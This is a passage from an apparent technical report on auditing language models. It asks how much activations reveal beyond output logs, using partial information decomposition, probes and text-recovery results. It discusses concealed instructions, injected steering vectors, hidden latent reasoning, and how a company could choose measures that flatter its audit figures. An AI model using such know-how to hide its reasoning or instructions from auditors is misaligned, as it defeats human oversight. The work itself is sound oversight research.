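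They also looked for collisions in six trained models, counting vectors from two different prompts as a collision if they were less than 0.000001 apart. They found none among 100,000 prompts (about 5 billion pairs). The closest pair in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.62 apart. They then took the ten prompts whose vectors were closest together, added every token in the vocabulary to each in turn, and found no collisions among more than 343 billion pairs per model.

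Their algorithm SIPIT recovers the text from the vectors at every position in one layer. It tries tokens until one reproduces the first vector, keeps that token, and moves on to the second vector. On GPT-2 Small it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens without an error, in 28 seconds on average. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) takes it as settled that recovery is possible and compares methods. SIPIT took 0.65 seconds per token, against 17.8 for an alternative that chooses a token only at the end of its search. So an engineer with a full recording of the activations could rebuild the log from it, at least for short texts.

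Real computers don't meet the theorem's conditions exactly. The theorem is about real numbers, while a vector of 4,096 numbers stored at 16 bits each holds at most 65,536 bits. A token from Llama-3.1-8B's vocabulary can carry up to 17 bits, so beyond roughly 3,900 tokens there are more possible texts than possible vectors, and some texts must share a vector. Nearly all of those texts are gibberish, which makes the problem less serious. It also matters little if the engineer records the vector at every position, because each vector then has to identify only one more token.

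von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, tested rounding directly on models from the Llama 3 and Qwen families. There were no collisions at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but a few appeared at 4 bits, mostly in the deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues had found none at 4 bits, but they rounded the weights, which changes the function without rounding its results. Von Strauss also found that the prompts that were hardest to separate moved closer together, relative to how much they differed, as the texts grew longer. His version of the theorem excludes training with clipping or low-precision updates, both of which are common. For commercial models, then, the tests carry more weight than the proof. They suggest that a full recording at normal precision determines the log, while a heavily compressed one may not.

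Injectivity means that the log provides no information beyond the activations (U_O = S = 0). Whether the activations provide information beyond the log depends on whether the text determines the hidden state.

### What opens a gap

A network with fixed weights always computes the same activations from the same text, apart from small rounding differences. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) reports a test in which six models generated 30 tokens twice, once with the usual stored results for earlier tokens (the KV cache) and once with everything recomputed from the text at every step. The outputs were identical when the highest-scoring token was chosen each time. Anyone with the weights and the full text can therefore reconstruct the internal state by running the model again.

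This limits the earlier observation that two models can produce the same log even when one gives "approve" a probability of 51 per cent and the other gives it 99 per cent. Models with the same weights that process the same text give the same probability, so if identical logs come from different internal states, something outside the log must differ.

A concealed instruction is the plainest case. If the hidden state contains exactly what is in O and K, then

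I(T;H|O) = I(T;O,K|O) = I(T;K|O)

The activations help the auditor exactly as much as the concealed instruction would. The company could therefore remove the auditor's disadvantage by disclosing the instruction, without recording any activations. The decomposition with K as a source then also shows where the 0.531 bits in the exclusive-or example come from. The same reasoning applies if the company switches between versions of the model without recording which one it used, because the version is then a private input, even though it isn't text.

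Someone can also change the hidden state directly. *Latent Introspection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers added a "steering vector", a fixed pattern that represents a concept, to the middle layers of a Qwen model while it built the cache for the first exchange of a conversation. They then removed the vector and asked the model whether anyone had injected a concept. The first exchange was fixed in advance, so its text was the same with or without the injection, and only the cache held evidence of it. An auditor with a perfect transcript would still lack this private input.

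Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a company may remove these from the log. This can create a gap between what the log reveals and what the activations reveal, even if no one has concealed an instruction. When the software draws the tokens of the reasoning at random, the prompt doesn't determine them. Suppose that for the same invoice the model writes "the supplier looks fine" half the time and "the supplier looks doubtful" the other half, and then acts accordingly. If the log contains only the prompt, it gives no information about the action, whereas the activations after the reasoning give 1 bit. But if the software always picks the highest-scoring token, the prompt determines the reasoning, and an observer with the weights could recompute the missing steps.

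The same distinction applies to models that reason without words. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) compares written reasoning with "latent" reasoning, in which the model passes continuous vectors from one step to the next. With the vocabulary above, a written token can carry at most 17 bits, while a vector can carry up to 65,536 at 16 bits per number. These capacities are only upper limits, so they don't show that latent reasoning hides thousands of times more from an auditor. If the model computes the vectors from the visible text without any randomness, they add no information to that text.

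*Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026) presents a design of this kind, which feeds the hidden state of each generated token into the processing of the next. Replaying this feedback one token at a time over the stored text reproduces the original cache, and three or four passes over the whole text come very close, but running the text through the model in the ordinary way does not reproduce it. The log therefore still determines the hidden state, but to reconstruct it an auditor needs to know how the model uses its feedback.

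Logs may also lack earlier messages, web search results or the contents of a memory file. The missing text plays the part of K, and the same equation gives its value. Incomplete activation records have the opposite effect. If the engineer keeps only one layer, or bins the activations into a few categories, H may no longer determine O. The log's unique information and the synergy can then reappear, and binning alone can produce synergy unrelated to the model.

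### Observers with limited computing power

So far the outsider could carry out any calculation, however long, because mutual information places no limit on computation. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of a message encrypted with a public key. The encrypted text has the same mutual information with the message's topic as the plain text does, because unlimited computation could break the code. An ordinary reader, however, could learn the topic only from the plain text.

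They therefore define information relative to an observer. Let V be the family of predictors that the observer can use, such as all linear classifiers. If f[o](t) is the probability that a predictor f assigns to action t after seeing the log o, then the uncertainty that remains is the average surprise of the best predictor in the family:

Ent_V(T|O) = min over f in V of the average of log₂(1/f[O](T))

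Usable information is the reduction in this uncertainty:

I_V(O→T) = Ent_V(T) − Ent_V(T|O)

where Ent_V(T) is the same quantity for predictors that see nothing. Xu and colleagues require that the family allow a predictor to ignore its input, which keeps usable information from going below zero. If V contains every possible predictor, the definition reduces to mutual information. Otherwise, computation can create usable information, as decryption does. They also show that one can estimate it reliably from data when the family is simple enough, with an error that typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples.

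Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, extended this to the question an auditor would ask, which is how much a representation adds for an observer who already has a baseline. With the log as the baseline,

I_V(H→T|O) = Ent_V(T|O) − Ent_V(T|O,H)

To estimate it, one trains two probes, which are small classifiers that predict the target. Both receive the log, but one also receives the activations while the other receives a row of zeros in their place. The estimate is the difference between their average losses on new data.

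A simpler method trains one probe on the activations alone and another on the log alone, then subtracts the second result from the first. Ignoring computational limits, this gives I(T;H) − I(T;O), which equals U_H − U_O, while conditional probing gives U_H + S. The simpler method therefore subtracts any information that only the log provides, and it misses synergy. Hewitt and colleagues compared the two methods by measuring how well the layers of the language model ELMo predict a word's part of speech, with the word itself as the baseline. The simpler method gave 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second, while conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the apparent loss between layers was therefore information that the word already provided.

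They chose usable information because an injective function preserves all mutual information. A table that assigns a different whole number to every sentence would have the same mutual information with any property of the sentence as a language model's vectors do. Language models are injective, at least to a good approximation, so an auditor has the same problem and cannot use mutual information to distinguish a model's vectors from such a table.

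The exclusive-or shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that the log contains both input bits and that the action is their exclusive-or with 10 per cent errors. The log has 0.531 bits of mutual information with the action, and the hidden state adds nothing. But an outsider who can use only linear classifiers on the two bits does no better than a coin toss, because neither bit favours either action, so the log gives this outsider 0 bits of usable information. If one number in the hidden state equals the exclusive-or of the two bits, a linear classifier can read it, and internal access gives the same outsider all 0.531 bits.

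Such a gap measures computation that the network has done and the outsider hasn't, so it isn't evidence that anyone has concealed anything. It can also vanish if the outsider uses better predictors. Here, adding the product of the two bits to the linear classifier's inputs would be enough. As Almudévar and Ortega put it, representations that look different to a rigid observer may be identical to a more expressive one. A figure for usable information is therefore incomplete without the family of predictors used to compute it, and an auditor would do well to report figures for several families, from linear classifiers to a large language model that reads the log.

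In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026), researchers copied hidden states from a run with written reasoning into a run in which the model answered the same school maths problem directly. The model could then answer correctly even when the written reasoning was wrong. The question determines the right answer, so an observer with unlimited computing power could work it out without the hidden states, but someone who relied on the incorrect written steps would have been misled.

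An average can hide the cases an auditor cares about most. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version of usable information for single cases. Its value is negative when the predictor would have done better to ignore its input. By applying the same calculation to the two probes, an auditor could list the transcripts where the activations changed the prediction most and read those first.

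### Four parts of usable information

For limited observers, the rule that U_O = S = 0 no longer applies, even if the hidden state contains the whole log. Suppose that O and K are independent fair bits, the action copies K without errors, and the hidden state stores both bits in a single number, K + 2O. This number determines the action, so for an unlimited observer the hidden state has 1 bit of unique information and there is no synergy. A linear classifier given only this number must separate 0 and 2 from 1 and 3, and extracts just 0.15 bits. Given O as well, it can subtract 2O and recover K exactly. The log alone gives no information about the action, so for this observer the hidden state has 0.15 bits of unique information and the synergy is 0.85 bits. The split has a practical meaning again here, because a linear monitor given only the activations would miss most of what it would catch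 if it also had the log.

Kleinman and colleagues supplied the missing definition, a redundancy measure for a restricted family of predictors. They train two predictors, one for each source, to predict the target as well as possible under the condition that both always give the same probabilities. Usable redundant information is the uncertainty about the target minus the average loss of the two:

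R_V = Ent(T) − ½[loss of f₁ on O + loss of f₂ on H], with f₁ and f₂ in agreement

In practice they replace strict agreement with a penalty for disagreement. This gave the expected values in small examples, including 1 bit of redundancy in a system that also has 1 bit of synergy from an exclusive-or.

The penalty strongly affects the measured redundancy. In one of their tests, one source fully determines the target, and the other is a near-perfect copy with a rare error. They report 0.99 bits of redundancy. If the two predictors had to agree in every possible case, including the rare errors, they would have to give the same probabilities for every input, and the redundancy would be zero. A log and a hidden state that almost always agree could therefore be measured as fully redundant or not redundant at all, depending on how strictly one enforces agreement.

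*Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (Goel, Ritter and Gurevych, 2026) applies this measure to an actual audit question. Unlearning is meant to remove the influence of particular training data from a model, for example after a deletion request. The two sources are the model's hidden states for the same text before and after unlearning, and the target is whether the text belongs to the data the model should forget. Redundant information is then knowledge that survived unlearning, and information unique to the original model is knowledge that unlearning removed. The predictors are two logistic-regression probes, which are linear classifiers.

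Ordinary mutual information would be useless for this purpose. If both hidden states identify the text, and the text determines whether it is on the list, all the information is redundant, whatever the unlearning method did. With the restricted probes, Goel and colleagues found differences. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 0.41 bits survived a simple method called gradient ascent and 0.08 bits survived a method called RMU, while a model retrained without the data had 0.002. Attacks that tried to recover the data were also more successful when more information had survived. They conclude that tests of a model's outputs give only weak assurance, and that a serious audit needs access to the internals.

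Their figures should be read with some caution. Their equations require the surviving and removed information to add up to what the original model contained, which can't depend on the unlearning method applied afterwards. For Llama, however, the sum ranges from 0.63 bits with gradient ascent to 0.89 with RMU. If all the methods started from the same model, as the comparison implies, either the estimates are off by as much as a quarter of a bit or the two columns don't quite match their definitions. Goel and colleagues also acknowledge that their method gives a lower bound on the surviving information. They argue, fairly, that a high value is still enough to fail a model. But a model with a low value shouldn't pass on that basis alone, since knowledge that a linear probe cannot find would count as removed.

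No published decomposition of usable information appears to use the log and the hidden state as its two sources. An auditor could build one by training a probe on the log, a probe on the hidden state, a probe on both, and a pair of probes, one on each source, that are penalised for disagreeing. Comparing the log probe with the joint probe shows how much usable information internal access adds for an observer using those probes. The other probes are needed only to split that gain into information available from the hidden state alone but not the log, and information that requires both.

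## Mathematical evidence: rival definitions and impossibility results

An auditor has to choose a definition of redundancy before splitting the value of internal access into unique information (U_H) and synergy (S). The poker study used I_min, which compares the two sources' specific information for each state of the target. Minimum mutual information (MMI), the BROJA measure and shared exclusions are well-known alternatives, and they can disagree about whether a system has any synergy.

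### Three alternatives to I_min

MMI sets redundancy to the smaller of the two sources' mutual informations with the target:

R = min{I(T;O), I(T;H)}

Barrett introduced MMI for variables with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. According to Liardi and colleagues, it became popular because it agrees with I_min and BROJA when there are two Gaussian sources and a single Gaussian target. A drawback is that the less informative source can never have unique information. If the log gives 0.28 bits about the next action and the activations give 0.53, MMI sets the log's unique information, U_O, to zero, even if the two sources give quite different information about the action.

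BROJA takes its name from the initials of Bertschinger, Rauh, Olbrich, Jost and Ay, who proposed it in 2014. It defines unique information first and obtains the other parts by subtraction:

U_H = min over Q of I_Q(T;H|O)

Q ranges over all joint distributions of T, O and H in which each source keeps its actual joint distribution with the target, so only the way the two sources occur together may change. I(T;H|O) always equals U_H + S. BROJA is based on the assumption that synergy depends on how the sources occur together and unique information does not. Minimising I(T;H|O) over Q therefore removes as much synergy as possible, and what is left counts as unique. BROJA works only for two sources.

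The shared-exclusions measure starts from single cases. Suppose the log reads o, the hidden state is h and the action is t. Someone with the log knows that O = o, and someone with the activations knows that H = h. Both of them know that at least one of these statements is true. Redundancy is the information that this common knowledge gives about the action:

r = log₂ [p(t | O = o or H = h) / p(t)]

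R is the average of r over all cases. Common knowledge can make the true action look less likely than before, so both r and R can be negative.

### Two independent bits

The standard test case is the two-bit copy, the earlier example in which the target consists of two independent bits. Suppose T records whether the model approves an invoice and which of two accounts it charges, with all four combinations equally likely. The log contains only the approval, and the activations encode only the account. Each source gives 1 bit of information about T, and together they give 2.

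Under I_min, each source provides 1 bit of specific information about each of the four combinations. The minimum is always 1, so R is 1 bit, neither source has unique information and the remaining bit is synergy. MMI gives the same result, because each source has 1 bit of mutual information with the target. Under BROJA, the target fixes the value of both sources, so the only possible Q is the actual distribution. I(T;H|O) is 1 bit for that distribution, so each source has 1 bit of unique information, with no redundancy or synergy. Under shared exclusions, the common knowledge rules out one of the four combinations and raises the probability of the true one from 1/4 to 1/3. That gives 0.42 bits of redundancy, 0.58 bits of unique information for each source and 0.42 bits of synergy.

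Most people side with BROJA at first. Harder and colleagues raised this case against I_min in 2013. Liardi and colleagues illustrate the intuition with two unrelated time series. If the target is the next value of both, we expect the past of each series to be informative only about that series's future.

The opposing argument is that the four combinations could just as well be called A, B, C and D. The log then narrows the target to A or B, and the activations narrow it to A or C, so both rule out D. Nothing in the probabilities marks the target as a pair, so there is no obvious basis for a measure that uses only probabilities to treat it as one. This argument supports a redundancy above zero, but not a full bit.

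The definitions also disagree about less artificial systems. The table shows the synergy under each of them, in bits.

| Example | I_min | MMI | BROJA | Shared exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action is the exclusive-or of the sources | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Two-bit copy | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.42 |
| Approve, refer or reject; each source singles out one option | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Cards decide whether to bet, opponent's wager decides how much | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.42 |
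| Each time, only one of the sources shows the action | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

I_min, MMI and shared exclusions each give the two-bit copy as much synergy as the exclusive-or, though the amount is lower under shared exclusions. Under these definitions, we can't tell from a report of synergy whether anyone has to combine the sources to learn something new.

The fourth row applies this to poker. Suppose a player bets nothing with a weak hand and matches her opponent's wager, small or large, with a strong one. Both hands are equally likely, as are both wagers. Her cards give 1 bit of information about her bet, his wager gives 0.5 and the two together give 1.5. I_min assigns 0.5 bits to synergy. BROJA assigns none, with 1 bit unique to her cards and 0.5 to his wager. She is hardly concealing her response, since he can set the size of any bet she makes by choosing his wager, though one could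 argue that she does combine the two sources because his wager matters only when her hand is strong.

The sharks in the poker study weren't exactly like this player, since their cards had no unique information in the main analysis. Still, another non-negative definition could only lower their synergy. *Unique Informations and Deficiencies* (Banerjee, Olbrich and colleagues, 2018) restates a theorem that BROJA gives the least synergy of all non-negative definitions whose unique information depends only on each source's own relation to the target. I_min and MMI both belong to this group. If a re-analysis with BROJA still found synergy among the sharks, every definition in the group would give at least as much.

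### Unique information and decisions

A theorem by the statistician David Blackwell gives BROJA's unique information a practical meaning. Suppose an auditor must choose between the log and the activations, then take an action whose loss depends on what the model does. The log is at least as good as the activations in Blackwell's sense if it leads to an expected loss at least as low in every decision problem. Blackwell proved that this is true exactly when someone with only the log could process it, possibly adding random noise, to produce something with the same statistical relation to the target as the activations. BROJA sets U_H to zero in exactly these cases. If U_H is above zero, there is at least one decision problem in which the activations alone are better than the log alone.

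The auditor may not care about that decision. For example, the activations might better predict which of two accounts the model charges, while the auditor is looking for fraud. The comparison is also between the log and the activations alone, not between the log and both sources together. In the exclusive-or case, U_H is zero and the activations are useless on their own, but combined with the log they determine the target exactly.

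The size of U_H does limit how much is at stake. From two results that Banerjee and colleagues prove, it follows that if costs run from zero to a maximum L, replacing the log with the activations can lower the expected cost by at most

L × √(U_H × ln 2 / 2)

If U_H is 0.01 bits and the worst mistake costs $1,000, the saving is at most about $59 per invoice, and for most decisions it would be smaller. That limit is still higher than one might expect from a hundredth of a bit, so an auditor shouldn't dismiss a small value of U_H without considering the cost of a mistake.

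The last row of the table shows why BROJA has critics. For each invoice, a coin toss decides whether the action appears in the log or in the activations, and the other record is blank. BROJA gives 0.5 bits of redundancy, 0.5 bits of synergy and no unique information, because the log and the activations have the same statistical relation to the action, so neither is better for any decision. Many people would say instead that each source has half a bit of unique information. BROJA gets its result by replacing the real distribution with an invented one in which both records show the action half of the time and both are blank the other half. Critics say this artificially inflates the correlation between the sources.

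James, Emenheiser and Crutchfield (2018), in *Unique Information and Secret Key Agreement*, trace the dispute to two pictures of what the sources are. If the sources are inputs that produce the target, each one clearly contributes by itself half of the time. If they are imperfect views of an existing target, like two witnesses of the same event, both give the same kind of account and neither offers anything unique. James and colleagues find that BROJA fits the second picture. An audit is closer to the first, because the prompt and any concealed instruction come before the action and help to produce it.

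### What "encrypted" can mean

Frey described private cards as a form of encryption, so we can compare PID with actual cryptography. In secret key agreement, two parties and an eavesdropper each observe a different one of three related variables many times. The two parties may exchange messages, but the eavesdropper reads them all. The secret key rate is the number of bits per observation that the two parties can agree on without the eavesdropper learning anything about those bits.

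If one party sees the target, the other sees the hidden state and an eavesdropper sees the log, then in the two-bit copy both parties know which account the model charges and the eavesdropper does not. The parties therefore share 1 bit of perfect key without sending any message. BROJA's unique information is also 1 bit, whereas I_min gives zero. This is a strong argument against taking a zero under I_min to mean that the private source has no information of its own, including the zero for the poker players' cards.

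Banerjee and colleagues proved that BROJA's U_H is an upper limit on the key rate when only the party who sees the target may send messages. If both parties may send messages, they can sometimes agree on a key even when U_H is zero. But if the eavesdropper can forge messages as well as read them, no key is possible when U_H is zero. Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) showed in *Unique Information and Secret Key Decompositions* that U_H never exceeds one of the best known upper limits on the two-way rate. They conjecture that it never exceeds the two-way rate itself.

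Defining unique information as a key rate doesn't work in general. James and colleagues tried four versions, which differed in who may send messages. In one of their examples, the sources have 0.31 and 0.50 bits of mutual information with the target, and no key is possible without messages. Both unique parts would then be zero, so the redundancy would be 0.31 bits when calculated from one source and 0.50 bits when calculated from the other. Three of the four versions fail in this way. In the fourth, only the party with the target sends messages. An extensive computer search found no contradiction in this version, although Rauh and colleagues state that one-way key rates can also violate the consistency condition.

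Synergy does not measure secrecy, however. In the exclusive-or case all the information is synergistic, yet James and colleagues put the key rate at zero even when both parties may send messages. One party sees only the action and the other sees only the private bit, and these two variables share no information. Banerjee and colleagues point out that if the first party also has the log, she can work out the private bit, and the two parties then share a perfect key.

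The comparison with encryption works better if the opponent's wager is the message, the player's cards are the key and her bet is the encrypted text. If her bet is the exclusive-or of the other two, someone who sees only the bet learns nothing about the wager. Her bets are then "encrypted" in the sense that they look unrelated to his. A low I(T;O) expresses this without requiring a definition of synergy.

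However, the opponent already knows the message, since he placed the wager himself. If he also knows her rule, he can work out from her bet whether her hand is strong. Her next bet is protected because the next hand brings new cards, just as a one-time pad is secure because nobody reuses the key. But a language model's concealed instruction may well stay the same from one invoice to the next. If it does, an auditor who knew the exclusive-or rule could work out the concealed bit from a single logged action and predict all the other actions. "Encrypted" is therefore a poor description of a fixed instruction, even if a decomposition finds a lot of synergy.

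### Adding up over parts of the target

An auditor will often care about more than one action. The target might be a sequence of steps, or whether an answer was deceptive together with what it was about. Ordinary mutual information handles this with a chain rule: the information about a pair is the information about its first part plus the information about its second part once the first is known. The target chain rule demands the same of redundancy:

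R about (T₁,T₂) = R about T₁ + R about T₂ given T₁

*Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* proves that no PID can satisfy this rule, keep all its parts non-negative and also be invariant under re-encoding. Invariance means that relabelling a variable's values without merging any of them does not change the result.

The proof uses only the exclusive-or. Let O and K be independent fair bits, and let the action X be their exclusive-or. For example, O could record whether the supplier is new, and K could be a concealed flag. The target is the pair (O, X), and the sources are O and K.

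If we take O first, the two sources share no information about it, because K carries none. Once O is known, they also share no information about X, because the source O provides nothing further. The total redundancy is therefore 0 bits.

If we take X first, neither source alone carries any information about it, so they share none. But once X is known, each source determines O, because K and X together give O. The sources then share 1 bit about O, so the total redundancy is 1 bit. Both calculations use the same pair as the target, listed in a different order.

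The example also explains the disagreement over the two-bit copy. O and X together determine K, so the pair (O,X) re-encodes the pair (O,K), which is the two-bit copy. BROJA gives 0 bits, which matches the first order, and I_min gives 1 bit, which matches the second, but neither satisfies the chain rule in both orders. Shared exclusions satisfies it in both, with 0.42 + 0 bits in one order and −0.58 + 1 bits in the other.

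To achieve this, shared exclusions violates more than non-negativity. It assigns 0.42 bits of redundancy about O even though K carries no information about O, and −0.58 bits about X even though neither source carries any. The paper shows that some such violation is unavoidable, because the contradiction remains if we replace non-negativity with two much weaker conditions: a source with no information about the target shares none, and two sources that each determine the target share all the information about it.

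The paper defends a negative value as misinformation. Suppose O and K are both 0, so X is also 0. The observers' common knowledge is that at least one of the bits is 0, which leaves three equally likely combinations, and X is 0 in only one of them. This lowers the probability of the true action from 1/2 to 1/3. The explanation is coherent, but an audit report that lists −0.58 bits of redundancy would need to include it.

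Of the three conditions, invariance under re-encoding matters most to an auditor. An engineer can store the same activations in different units or rotated coordinates without losing information. If the result depended on that choice, a company could change its audit figures without changing its model. I_min, MMI, BROJA and shared exclusions are all invariant because they use only the probabilities of values, not their labels. Usable information is not invariant. The linear classifier that extracted 0.15 bits from a hidden state of K + 2O would extract the full bit if the state stored K and O as separate numbers.

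An auditor who requires invariance and non-negative parts therefore has to give up the chain rule, and so can't add up redundancy or synergy over the steps of a transcript. The auditor can still add up I(T;O) and I(T;H|O), as long as each step's term conditions on the earlier steps.

### Three or more sources

With two sources, supplying the one missing definition determines all the parts. With more sources, the number of parts grows very quickly, because PID needs one for every way different combinations of sources might provide the same information. For instance, one part is the information available from the log alone and also from the activations and the concealed instruction together, but not from the activations or the instruction alone.

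| Sources | Parts | Measurable quantities |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 18 | 7 |
| 4 | 166 | 15 |
| 5 | 7,579 | 31 |

An auditor who treated the log, the concealed instruction and three layers of activations as five separate sources would have to interpret 7,579 numbers, and almost all of them would depend on the chosen definition.

BROJA's answer for the two-bit copy doesn't extend to three sources either. Take O, K and their exclusive-or X as the sources, and all three bits together as the target. Any two of the bits determine the third, so the target has only 2 bits of entropy. Each source provides 1 bit, which would add up to 3 bits if the sources shared nothing, so if no part is negative, at least two of them must share information. But the target is a re-encoded copy of any two of the sources, so by BROJA's answer no two of them should share any. Rauh and colleagues published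 a version of this result in 2014, and *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* shows that it holds under weaker assumptions.

Some researchers respond by changing the framework. Kolchinsky (2019), in *A novel approach to multivariate redundancy and synergy*, extends Blackwell's ordering to any number of sources and defines redundancy as the information in the most informative observation that is no better than any of the sources. He therefore drops the usual assumption linking what all sources share to what at least one of them provides. Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2025), in *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition*, present a three-source system in which the parts add up to more than the total, given the properties they require. They propose separate measures of unique information and synergy instead. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*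 objects that if "redundant" and "unique" information don't add up to what a source provides, at least one of them is misnamed.

### When part of the context is known

Auditors rarely start from nothing. They may already know the type of invoice, the customer or the text of the standard prompt. Gutknecht (2026), in *Partial Information Decomposition When Some Sources Are Known*, asks how a PID should treat such context, which counts as a further source. One way is to decompose everything at once, discard the parts that the context provides and regroup the rest. Another is to carry out a separate decomposition for each value of the context and average the results. Gutknecht, who also co-wrote the paper on the target chain rule, proves that the two methods agree exactly when redundancy obeys a source chain rule. With C for the context, the rule is

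R of (O,C) and (H,C) = I(T;C) + R of O and H given C

Two people who both know the context share what they learn from it, plus whatever their other sources share once the context is known. With three or more sources, no PID can both satisfy this rule and keep every part non-negative.

His counterexample uses two independent fair bits, the context C and the target T. One source is the larger of the two bits and the other is the smaller. In the invoice model, C is 0 for domestic invoices and 1 for foreign ones, T is 0 for "approve" and 1 for "refer", the log is the larger bit, and the activations are the smaller. For domestic invoices, the log shows the action correctly and the activations always read "approve". For foreign invoices, the activations show the action correctly and the log always reads "refer".

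An auditor who doesn't know the type of invoice gets 0.311 bits about the action from either source alone and 0.5 bits from both together. The separate amounts add up to 0.123 bits more than the joint amount. If no part is negative, the sources must therefore share at least 0.123 bits, and adding the type, C, to both sources can't reduce what they share. But for each type of invoice, one of the sources is constant, so once the type is known they share nothing. The type by itself also reveals nothing about the action. The source chain rule therefore requires (O,C) and (H,C) to share 0 bits, while non-negativity requires at least 0.123.

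I_min keeps its parts non-negative, but two calculations that seem to measure the same thing give very different results. The log and the activations share 0.5 bits beyond the context if the auditor decomposes everything at once, but 0 bits if the auditor decomposes each invoice type separately. Shared exclusions obeys the source chain rule, but some of its parts are negative, and its redundancy falls from 0.21 bits to 0 when both sides include the invoice type.

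For an audit, the separate decompositions are easier to interpret. It would be misleading to call the log and the activations partly redundant when there is no type of invoice for which both show the action. In any case, the auditor should report what context the calculation took as given. The value of internal access also depends on that context, but the different values don't contradict each other. In this example, the activations add 0.19 bits for an auditor who has the log but ignores the type of invoice, and 0.5 bits for one who knows it.

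### Choosing a measure for the question

Defenders of PID reply that these results don't discredit the method. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* compares them with Arrow's theorem, which shows that no ranked voting system can meet every one of a set of reasonable conditions. People still vote, and they choose a system according to what matters to them. On this view, a measure with a compelling practical meaning can be worth having even if it violates a chain rule, and different questions may call for different measures. This is reasonable, but an auditor can rely on it only if an actual audit question determines which measure to use.

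Suppose a company wants to know whether it could monitor the activations and stop reading the log. It is comparing two sources for making decisions, so Blackwell's ordering is the right standard and BROJA is a natural choice of measure. If U_O, the log's unique information, is zero, the activations are at least as good as the log for every decision. The company can rely on a zero, but the size of a positive value depends partly on the choice of measure. Banerjee and colleagues, for example, define another measure that is zero in exactly the same cases as BROJA and never larger, but can be smaller.

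The poker study instead examined whether a player *combines* public and private information. A suitable measure should give positive synergy for the exclusive-or and zero for the two-bit copy. Arguably, it should also give zero when only one source at a time shows the action, since an observer can read whichever record isn't blank. BROJA meets the first two requirements but not the third. Shared exclusions meets the third but gives the exclusive-or and the two-bit copy the same synergy. I_min and MMI meet only the first. So none of the four is fully suitable for the question that prompted the use of PID in poker, which is also the one an auditor would most like to ask about a concealed instruction.

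An auditor who wants to add up results over a series of actions has reason to choose shared exclusions, because it is the only one of the four definitions that obeys the target chain rule. However, the auditor would then have to explain negative parts.

The freedom to choose a measure also lets people pick the one that gives the result they want. For the two-bit copy, a company could report no synergy by choosing BROJA, while a critic could report a full bit by choosing I_min, and both could defend their choice with published arguments. The auditor should therefore fix the measure before seeing the data and publish I(T;O), I(T;H) and I(T;O,H) alongside the result. From these three numbers, anyone can calculate the MMI decomposition and the full range that non-negative definitions allow.

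Defenders also point to practical success, such as neural networks whose units learn by increasing or decreasing particular PID quantities. This shows that the quantities can be useful even if their interpretation is disputed. But a quantity works for training as long as raising or lowering it improves the network. Readers of an audit report will take "synergy" to mean that the log and the activations together reveal something that neither reveals alone. In the two-bit copy, I_min gives a full bit of synergy even though the sources together reveal only what each reveals separately.

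## Tests on data with known answers: binning, sampling bias and estimators

In the examples so far, we knew every probability exactly. An auditor has only a limited number of records and must estimate the probabilities from them, usually after sorting each source into a few categories. Both the sorting and the shortage of records can make synergy appear where there is none, whichever definition of redundancy the auditor has chosen. Researchers measure these errors by running their methods on artificial data whose four parts they already know.

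### How binning creates synergy

Let t and r be independent fair bits. The model's action is T = t, and the log contains O = r, say whether the supplier is new. The hidden state is a single number,

H = 2(t xor r) + t

where xor is short for exclusive-or. H takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 equally often, and it is odd exactly when t is 1. So H alone determines the action, while the log gives no information about it. The correct answer is 1 bit of unique information for the hidden state. (H also determines O, which by itself rules out synergy.)

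If an analyst splits H at its median into "low" (0 or 1) and "high" (2 or 3), the binned variable keeps t xor r but discards t. The action is then the exclusive-or of the log and the binned hidden state, so the result is 1 bit of synergy and no unique information, although the analyst changed only the categories.

Other ways of dividing the four values give other answers:

| Categories of H | I(T;H) | I(T;O,H) | U_H | S |
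|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 1 / 2 / 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 / 1 or 2 / 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 2 / 3 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 0 or 1 / 2 or 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The log gives no information by itself, so R and U_O are zero in every row. All definitions with non-negative parts therefore agree on the other two parts, and a better definition of redundancy would not have helped.

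The value of internal access, U_H + S, is more reliable. Binning the hidden state can lower it, as in the two middle rows, but can't raise it, because the category contains no information that H lacks. Binning the log is riskier because it can raise the value. Suppose the log and the hidden state both copy the action, so that internal access adds nothing. If the analyst's categories for the log merge "approve" with "refer", the log looks uninformative and the activations seem to add a full bit. To avoid overstating the value of internal access, an auditor should therefore describe the log in as much detail as the number of records allows.

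### Too few records

That number is usually the tighter limit. Suppose a cluster of similar activations occurs in only four records, and the model's action is a coin toss unrelated to the cluster. The four actions split evenly three times in eight. Otherwise one action is more common in the cluster, and the standard "plug-in" calculation, which treats observed frequencies as true probabilities, counts the imbalance as information. Averaging over many clusters doesn't cancel the error, because chance patterns make the sources look more informative than they are.

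Ince, Schultz and Panzeri (2015), in *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities*, give a first-order formula for this upward bias. When every state of the source can occur with every state of the target, it reduces to

bias ≈ (number of source states − 1)(number of target states − 1) / (2N ln 2)

in bits, where N is the number of records. Suppose an auditor sorts the logs into 50 clusters and the activations into another 50, and has 10,000 records of a model that either approves or refers. For each source alone, the bias is 49/(20,000 × 0.693), or about 0.0035 bits. The two sources together have 2,500 possible states, so the bias of I(T;O,H) is about 0.18 bits.

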